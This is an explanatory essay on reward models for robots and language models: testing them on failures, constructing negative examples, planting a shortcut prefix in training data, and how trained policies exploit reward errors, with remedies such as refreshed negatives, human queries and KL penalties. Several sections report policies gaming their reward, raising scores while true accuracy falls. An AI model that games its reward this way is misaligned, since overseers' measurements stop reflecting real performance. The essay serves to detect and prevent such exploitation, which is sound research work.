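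The three models' accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low to mid 0.60s on turning objects to a new position and on pouring. It was between 0.52 and 0.62 on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing gives 0.5.

Only 47 of the tasks involved tools. If each supplied one pair, the 95% interval around 0.62 would run from 0.48 to 0.76, so even the best of the three models might have done no better than chance. Tasks with more runs supply more pairs, but those pairs aren't independent. The drop from pick-and-place tasks to tool tasks is better supported, because the higher figure comes from 427 tasks and all three models show the drop. Adding up rewards over frames may also have lowered the models' scores, since a slow run collects more reward than a quick one unless all the videos have the same length.

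In two videos, reward models kept raising the reward while a robot made a mistake. In one, filmed on the team's own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot lifted the lid, moved it towards the table and hit the bowl with it. All three models gave high rewards that kept rising through the collision. In the other, a robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate, and GVL and ReWiND kept raising the reward while some of the nuts spilled outside the plate.

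ReWiND scores a lid hitting a bowl too highly because of its training data. Successful recordings rarely contain collisions, and playing them backwards doesn't add any, so the data has few examples of how to score one. The frames around the collision look like those of a lid that is nearly in place, which score high. Dopamine's progress labels also reward getting closer to the goal, however roughly the robot does it.

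### Showing a model what failure looks like

Tian and colleagues then tried to improve GVL without training it, by adding descriptions of typical failures to its prompt. For each task, a language model condensed the evaluators' written comments into short descriptions, such as grasping the right object but not letting go. Adding them barely changed the accuracy.

Adding images from real failed runs to the descriptions raised accuracy by about 8 points on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing. Failures on these tasks are easy to see, for example when the robot grabs the wrong object. The images didn't help on tool use.

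The last version also gave GVL an example of a failed run with a reward for each frame. RoboArena has only one score per run, so the team had GVL score each pair of runs ten times, kept a set of rewards whose totals agreed with the person's choice, and used the rewards for the worse run as the example. Adding the example raised accuracy by about 10 points on tool use and pouring. In one video the robot dropped a wiper partway through, and GVL lowered the reward sharply at that moment only when its prompt included such an example.

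The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains would probably be smaller on a new task. The groups with the largest gains are also small, with 47 tool-use tasks and 30 pouring tasks. The experiment compares real failures with written descriptions, not with constructed videos that carry the same frame-by-frame rewards. It is good evidence that GVL needed visual examples of failure, but weaker evidence that the failures had to be real.

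Tian and colleagues also answer four objections. The first is that vision-language models have already been trained on plenty of accidents from the web. They reply that this footage mostly lacks robot behaviour labelled with human judgements of what deserves a penalty, which a robot reward model needs. Their test supports this reply, since GPT-5 was presumably trained on many examples of spills and still raised the reward for the spilled nuts.

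Tian and colleagues point out that people judge the same behaviour accurately without force, touch or sound, so the cameras' failure to record these signals may not explain the reward model's errors. This seems right for collisions and spills, although a person watching the video also knows from experience how it feels to handle a bowl.

Another suggestion is to skip the failures that take a lot of resources to produce and have reward models report their uncertainty instead. The reply is that nobody can measure how often a model wrongly approves a failure without failures to test it on. I find this the most convincing of the four answers.

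The final objection is that robots should follow formal rules instead of learned rewards. These rules could be written in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that must hold over time. Tian and colleagues respond that such rules have been hard to extend to open-ended settings but may work alongside learned rewards. They concede more here because a rule that the lid must never touch the bowl would have detected the collision.

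They ask robotics teams to stop discarding the failures that already occur in testing and daily use. They also want better simulated failures, more shared testing on real robots, and benchmarks in which people label rewards throughout a run. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) confirms that the large robot collections consist mostly of successes. Newer collections have begun to add failures. RoboMIND, for example, has about 5,000, with notes on their causes.

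### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A program that constructs incorrect outputs can break only the requirements that somebody has thought of. For example, an instruction to pour nuts onto a plate doesn't mention spilling, because any person would take it for granted that the nuts shouldn't be spilled. Relabelling the instruction gives an example of a robot pouring the wrong thing, and clipping the video gives one of a robot stopping too soon, but neither gives an example of a robot pouring the right thing carelessly. A builder can add spills once someone points them out, but people take a great many other requirements for granted.

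Safety has the same problem, and the examples are harder to collect. A robot that scrapes its gripper along the table but finishes the job has followed the instruction, and a reward model trained without examples of scraping has not been taught to penalise it. In language, a correct solution to the pencil question might mock the pupil for asking. The planted errors in the training data are all arithmetic, so the score for mockery depends on what the model learned earlier.

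A reward model can miss a type of mistake that it was trained to catch. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a video of a robot that was told to put an onion in a big pot but left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. The two RoboReward models gave it 4 and 5 out of 5, although they had been trained on this kind of mismatch using relabelled instructions. The developers of a rival model chose this single example, but it resembles the false detections in Robometer's real-robot test.

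### Taste

Pairs that test taste are harder to construct automatically than pairs that test safety, because a dull story has no error that a program could insert. *Beyond Correctness: Evaluating Subjective Writing Preferences Across Cultures* (2025), from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tests reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, two-thirds of them English and the rest Chinese. (It is not the maths study with the same short title.) Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed about 15% for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by a point or more, and the texts weren't very different in length.

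Four ordinary reward models, which give each text a single score, agreed with people on 52.7% of the pairs on average, although models of this kind reach about 95% on RewardBench. Apparently they have learned mostly to spot errors, and these pairs contain few. Fourteen language models acting as judges did little better, at 53.9%.

Three reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict averaged about 65%. The best of them reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% for the whole group, which overstates their advantage.

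The breakdown by genre needs even more caution. The ordinary models' scores on Chinese poetry range from 18.2% to 81.8%, which the paper treats as a sign of instability, but chance could explain that range. These scores match 2 and 9 right out of 11, and most of the other scores in the genre also fit a total of 11, which suggests the genre had only 11 pairs. Someone guessing on 11 pairs would get between 2 and 9 right about 99% of the time. Two of the models also have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, so most of one row was probably copied from the other by mistake.

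Reward models trained on human preferences from the right genre can still disagree with people. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on Reddit users' preferences between stories. When people judged newly generated stories, they disagreed with the reward model on about 40% of the pairs. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how reward models and voters on a public website rank answers to a simpler question, what the greatest thing ever is. The average Kendall's tau was 0.29, meaning a model and the voters put about 65% of the pairs in the same order.

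Positive examples can teach a reward model what people find attractive even when the negative examples can't. In GAN-RM's user study, volunteers preferred the trained generator's images about three-quarters of the time, though nobody had defined what made the 500 pictures chosen as positive examples attractive.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Human comparisons are slow to collect, but developers can test a reward model for a suspected shortcut without them. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind took 700,000 preference pairs and added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to each preferred answer with a probability of 10%. They then trained two reward models on the altered data, an ordinary one and one with their own remedy, called RRM.

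They then sampled 8 or 64 new answers to each prompt, added the same prefix to some of them at random, at rates from 5% to 50%, and counted how often the answer with the highest score had the prefix. A reward model that ignores the prefix should pick such answers about as often as they occur. With 64 answers and a rate of 5%, at least one answer has the prefix with probability $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96%, so a model for which the prefix outweighs everything else would pick an answer with the prefix almost every time. RRM picked answers with the prefix less often than the ordinary model did.

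The remedy uses mismatched pairs. In some, a good answer to another prompt, with its prefix, loses to an answer that fits the prompt. In others, both answers belong to other prompts and count as a tie. The prefix therefore also appears on losing answers and predicts the winner less well. Mismatched pairs teach the model little about quality, but they can remove a shortcut that the builder hasn't identified. On unaltered data, the method raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from safety and harder chat prompts, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

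Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher version of the test with the same prefix in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They added the prefix to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If the prefix is independent of everything else, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss adds $\ln 16$, or 2.77 points, to the reward of an answer that has it. In the test pairs, 30% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones had the prefix, so it carried no information about which answer was preferred.

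The standard reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2% on familiar data and from 59.7% to 53.9% on other datasets. In 42% of the test pairs, exactly one answer has the prefix. If the prefix had decided all of those pairs and changed nothing else, accuracy on familiar data would have been about 62%. The actual accuracy was lower, so the model probably also learned less about the answers themselves. Its starting model had also been exposed to the prefix, which may have contributed to the lower accuracy.

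Yang and colleagues' remedy splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second scoring layer is trained to predict the preference from the other part, while that part is trained to be useless for the prediction. With this design, accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on familiar data and 1.1 points on other data.

Planting a prefix in the training data tests a training method. To check a finished reward model, the builder can add the prefix to existing answers and see whether their scores change. Both tests cover only the feature the builder thought of, and repairing one shortcut can strengthen others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a reward model trained to ignore length may rely more on flattery or a confident tone. It cites earlier work in which two methods for removing the preference for length lowered overall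 accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. After any repair, the builder should run the human test again.

### What human labels add

*Skywork-Reward-V2* trains reward models on preference pairs with only a small share of human labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of these pairs contain text written by language models, which also produced many of the labels. The team then selected 26 million pairs in two stages.

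The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran for eight rounds. People labelled some of the pairs, and language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs with human labels. The team then trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human labels. For each pair it got wrong, they fetched up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool for the next round. If it gave the right answer with probability $p$, they fetched $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so they also added examples when it was only narrowly right.

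The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. The reward model from the first stage checked each label, and language models decided the cases where it disagreed. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-checked labels alone and used it to filter the pairs. In a later sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels this process kept and 92% of those it reversed.

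People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. The number may be much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. Each label cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

The team measured the human contribution by repeating the first round with different kinds of selection and comparing average scores across reward model benchmarks. Selection by language models alone added 0.1 points, and selection by people added 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs with human labels raised the score by 0.9 points over language models alone. Over all eight rounds, the score reached 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. When the process also reversed labels that looked wrong, the scores were 83.0 with guidance and 74.5 without.

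In a separate experiment, annotators raised the score more when they had more help judging the answers. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points. Notes on what a good answer needed increased the gain to 1.1 points, and a full procedure that used search engines and language models to check facts and code increased it to 3.2. People without those tools agreed with the final human labels on 81% of the objective pairs, while language models with human-labelled examples agreed on 93%. This comparison slightly favours the language models because the people who made the final labels had used similar tools.

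Someone training a reward model on constructed pairs can use the human test to find which comparisons the model gets wrong. New labels on similar outputs are likely to help more than labels on random ones. Comparisons used for training can no longer be used for testing, so the next test needs new ones.

This repair probably helps less with matters of taste. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped any pair they couldn't decide. Creative writing makes up only 4.1% of the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that following set guidelines may miss minority preferences, and that one reward model may be unable to represent people with different preferences.

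## Training a policy on the reward and updating the negatives

When a policy starts training on a reward model, its bad outputs resemble the negatives, so their scores are fairly reliable. Each update makes high-scoring outputs more common, and eventually the policy produces bad outputs unlike any of the negatives. The cross-entropy loss has no term for outputs missing from the data, so nothing has pushed their scores down. Some of them score high by accident, and the policy learns to produce those.

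*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that scoring errors lead to exploitation only when they favour the outputs that selection picks.

### A rare fault among many samples

Suppose the maths policy answers the pencil question correctly 59.4% of the time. Another 1% of its answers have wrong working followed by a line falsely stating that the result was checked. Some of the textbook positives end with a checking line and none of the negatives do, so the reward model scores the falsely checked answers above all others. It ranks everything else correctly. Best-of-N then returns a falsely checked answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$.

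| N | Winner is falsely checked | Winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 93.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 7.6% |

The winner's average score keeps rising down the table, but accuracy peaks at about five samples. Stopping at the first acceptable answer, as Rho and Lee did, avoids most of the later drop in accuracy. If a threshold accepts the correct and the falsely checked answers but rejects the other wrong ones, the first accepted answer is correct 98.3% of the time.

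Best-of-N can only select from the original policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning samples from a policy that has already moved towards high scores, so its samples can also contain faults that the original policy almost never produced.

### Asking a person about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues rewarded robots with a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task. They report that a policy can exploit this reward by learning to reach states that are unlike the training images but that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. How much the policy does this depends strongly on the negatives. A fixed classifier would prevent it completely only if the negatives covered every state the robot could reach.

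Singh and colleagues' remedy is to ask a person about a few states during training. From the states seen since the last question, the program regularly picks the one that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and the person answers yes or no. The program adds the labeled image to the training data and trains the classifier a little more. The researchers also tried asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain, a common approach when labels are scarce, but it worked poorly. The policy exploits false successes, which have high scores, so asking about high-scoring states helps find them.

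The experiments used a real robot arm on three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into any free slot on a shelf. Training for each task started with 80 pictures of success and took between 90 minutes and four hours of practice. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | VICE and questions |
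|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed every trial and the combined method passed every one, even though the person labelled well under 1% of the states the robot visited. The results in the columns between them are less reliable. VICE, an earlier method that supplies negatives automatically, solved a simulated version of the mug task in all five training runs but failed completely on the real robot. In simulation, the results of both partial methods varied a lot from run to run.

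The classifier also had to give the robot some guidance before the robot succeeded. A classifier with a sharp boundary between success and failure gives almost the same reward to every unfinished attempt. Singh and colleagues smoothed the boundary by training on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. This helped greatly on two of three simulated tasks and slightly hurt performance on the third.

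### Labelling everything the policy does as bad

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (VICE; Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's negatives and retrains the classifier after each round of practice. The user supplies only the positives. If the policy finds a state that wrongly scores high, that state soon appears many times among the negatives and its score falls.

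Luo and colleagues, whose SERL package includes VICE, compare VICE to a generative adversarial network, with the policy as the generator, the classifier as the discriminator, and the pictures of success as the real images. One difference is that an image generator learns directly from how the discriminator's output changes with each pixel, while a robot's policy only receives a score for what it did.

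The drawback is that the policy's successes also become negatives. Suppose the positives are all successes, a fraction $q$ of the policy's states are successes that look like the positives, and the classifier trains on equal numbers of positives and negatives. A success is then $1/q$ times as common among the positives as among the negatives, so the ideal classifier gives it a probability of $1/(1+q)$ and a score of $\ln(1/q)$.

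| Share of the policy's states that are successes | Probability given to a success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Mislabelled negatives limit how high the score can go here too, but their share grows as the policy improves. While failures are common among the negatives, a success still scores far above a failure. Once the policy always succeeds, the positives and negatives are the same, and the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 for all of them. The new data then contains no failures to keep the scores of old failures low, so the policy could drift back towards them.

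VICE's classifier has a special form that deals with part of this problem. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, it outputs

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of taking that action. The policy's reward is $f$, not $D$. When training settles and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, $f$ should still equal the logarithm of the probability of success. This is a result about the ideal end point, and a real run may not reach it.

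Singh and colleagues changed VICE to draw its negatives from a store of everything the robot had done, which keeps old failures in the data. They also had the robot ask a person whether some states were successes. Confirmed successes are added to the positives, which partly offsets their label as negatives. Rejected states need no change because VICE has already labelled them negative. Without these questions, VICE depends entirely on the user's original pictures, and earlier work sometimes needed several thousand of them.

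### Learning the value directly

Robot training normally uses a reward model to score the current state and a separate value function to estimate how much reward will follow from an action. Recursive classification, the method in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021), leaves out the reward model and trains one classifier $C(s,a)$ to estimate whether an action will lead to success later.

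The success examples are positives with a label of 1. Every other state gets a label that depends on the classifier's output one step later, $C'$. Let $w = C'/(1-C')$, and let $\gamma$ be a number slightly below 1 that makes distant successes count for less. The loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell\big(C(s^*,a^*),\,1\big) + (1+\gamma w)\,\ell\left(C(s,a),\,\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}\right),$$

where $s^*$ is a success example, $a^*$ is the action the policy would take there, and $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy. If the next state looks hopeless, $w$ is 0 and the current state is an ordinary negative. If the classifier outputs 0.4 for the next state and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the current state gets a label of 0.40. Labels therefore spread backwards from the successes to the actions that lead there.

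In the ideal case, the odds $C/(1-C)$ equal the probability of future success, so $C$ is 0.5 for a state from which success is certain. VICE's classifier also settles at 0.5, but here 0.5 is the highest output, and failures get a lower one.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, with 200 success examples for each. It beat VICE and the other earlier methods on all seven, and it learned to hammer a nail and pick objects from a bin, two tasks on which the others made no progress. The comparison may put VICE at a disadvantage, because earlier work with it used many examples. All the methods struggled to learn the harder tasks from images, and the classifier's probabilities were not well calibrated.

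The method also assumes that the person who supplied the examples visited each state about as often as the robot does. Someone who usually puts things away at eye level will supply many pictures of high shelves, and a robot that mostly works near the floor will treat high shelves as better. The method also has no separate reward model that a builder could test against human judgement before training.

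### A frozen reward model and an updated one

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025, *Cooper*) measured how much a policy exploited a language reward model trained on automatic labels. Eleven language models answered maths problems, and a rule-based checker and a judge model labelled the 65,000 answers. The researchers kept the 58,700 answers on which the two labels agreed and used them to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model with binary cross-entropy. The reward model takes the reference answer and the policy's answer as input, and it judged 89.4% of answers correctly on a separate maths test.

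They then trained two small policies with GRPO, using either a frozen reward model or one that was updated as the policy trained. The second version, called Cooper, trained the reward model on new pairs at every step. The positive in each pair was an answer from the policy that the rule-based checker had accepted. For the negative, a language model rewrote that answer to reach a wrong result, and the checker confirmed that the result no longer matched the answer key. Unlike VICE, this procedure labels hardly any good outputs as negatives, but it needs an answer key.

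With the frozen version, the first policy's accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its average training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated version, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The table gives the average over five maths tests at the end of training. The frozen Qwen figure and its starting figure are recalculated from the five scores, because the published average of 38.9 for the frozen version doesn't match them.

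| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Updated reward model | 58.0 | 42.7 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |

The updated reward model's accuracy on the separate maths test stayed at about 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the frozen one's, so the test did not predict which version the policy would exploit. On problems with an answer key, the updated reward model in Cooper added only half a point over the rule-based checker alone. The experiment is stronger evidence for refreshing negatives than for using a reward model where a program can check the answers.

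### The wrong drawer

Exploitation doesn't always lower the policy's success rate. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind SERL) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer. The rewards came from Robometer or the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward, with the simulator's own record of success as a control. The table shows how often the robot opened the middle drawer and how often it opened the one above instead.

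| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A builder who looked only at the success rate would have approved all three policies. Robometer's overall accuracy looked good too. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. In most failures the robot barely moved anything, and these easy cases raised the overall accuracy.

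The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why both outcomes became more common. When the penalty is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the outputs it could replace. Under Robometer, right-drawer outcomes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer outcomes 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both right-drawer and wrong-drawer outcomes, even though the reward model ranked the two in the correct order.

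Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a similar cube nearby. The policy chose a cube by its position, so stacks of the right cube competed with stacks of the wrong one. In one of three arrangements, Robometer scored stacks of the wrong cube 0.67 on average and stacks of the right cube 0.55. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two, as predicted. On a real arm, the drawer policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the simulator's record.

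Both reward models had trained on mismatched instructions, but probably few of those instructions were wrong only about which of two similar objects to use. Luo and colleagues recommend adding negatives that show the same action on another object in the scene. They also found a fix that needs no new labels. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, redraws the images and scores those instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward, and wrong-drawer failures ended at 16%.

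### What the KL penalty can prevent

A KL penalty protects well against strange outputs but poorly against faults that the policy already has. Raising the probability of a fault from $p$ to nearly 1 requires a KL divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ from the starting policy. For gibberish that the starting policy would write once in a billion answers, this is 20.7, so even a modest penalty prevents it unless its score is enormous. For a fault in 1% of the starting answers, it is only 4.6. Going from 20% to 69% wrong stacks requires as little as 0.56, less than the 0.64 of best-of-4. (Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ from the original policy when no scores tie.)

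The penalty also restrains useful changes. If the falsely checked answers score 5 points above all the others, they grow from 1% to 60% of answers with a penalty weight of 1, but only to 11% with a weight of 2. The larger weight also halves every gain in the log-odds of a correct answer. In the drawer experiment, wrong-object failures grew with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler training only delayed them.

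How much divergence to allow depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, under simplified assumptions, the gain in true quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of training comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among outputs and $p$ is the fraction of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond about $\log(pM)$, more divergence brings no gain and risks exploitation. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. Their experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters fit this slow growth closely. The labels came from a larger reward model that also defined true quality, so the result doesn't cover constructed pairs with a shortcut, where more data repeats the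 same error.

Builders should also check which policy the penalty uses as its reference. Cooper's published algorithm uses the policy at the start of each step, not the original policy, and gives the penalty a weight of only 0.001. Such a penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but the policy can still drift far from the original over many steps.

Logged KL values can also be misleading. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL stayed below 0.01. If that is a per-token average, as it often is in such logs, the total KL for a 300-token answer is about 2.

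### A working routine

Before training, the builder can run Luo and colleagues' check on a few hundred outputs from the starting policy. A person sorts the failures into kinds, and the builder compares each kind's average score with the average score of the outputs it could replace. Any kind that scores above that average is likely to become more common during training, so the builder should add negatives of that kind first. In the maths example, this comparison would immediately single out the falsely checked answers.

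How often to refresh the negatives depends on who labels them. A program that can check the outputs can supply new pairs at every step, as in Cooper. When people provide the labels, far fewer may be enough. Singh and colleagues trained their robots by asking people a few dozen questions over the run, always about the highest-scoring recent outputs, and updated the classifier ten times for every 1,000 steps of practice. Image generators can take new negatives after each full round of training, as in GAN-RM. In every case, the old negatives should be kept and any good outputs should be removed from the new ones. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on new human feedback slows the decline in quality, but each round helps less than the last.

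During training, the builder needs a second measurement that the policy isn't trained on, such as human comparisons or a program's check on held-out prompts. For a short run, measuring every 50 steps or so is reasonable, since Cooper's frozen reward model failed within about 120 steps. The usual warning sign is a reward that rises while the second measurement stays flat or falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training reward rose to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. An unusually high reward is also suspicious, since one policy averaged a near-perfect reward while solving little more than half its problems. The builder should also count each kind of failure separately, because an overall success rate would have missed the wrong-drawer failures.

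*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows why the stopping rule should use the second measurement. A model trained on medical questions with written marking criteria reached its best score on unfamiliar questions, 31.2%, at about step 240. The training reward kept rising to 72%, but the model was worse at step 600 than at step 240. A simple rule is to save the policy at every check, stop after two or three checks without a new best score, and go back to the best saved version.

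With 200 prompts, the standard error of each check is about three points, so a single dip of two points is no reason to stop. Using the same prompts at every check makes changes easier to see. The best score is probably partly luck, so the builder should measure that version's final quality on new prompts.
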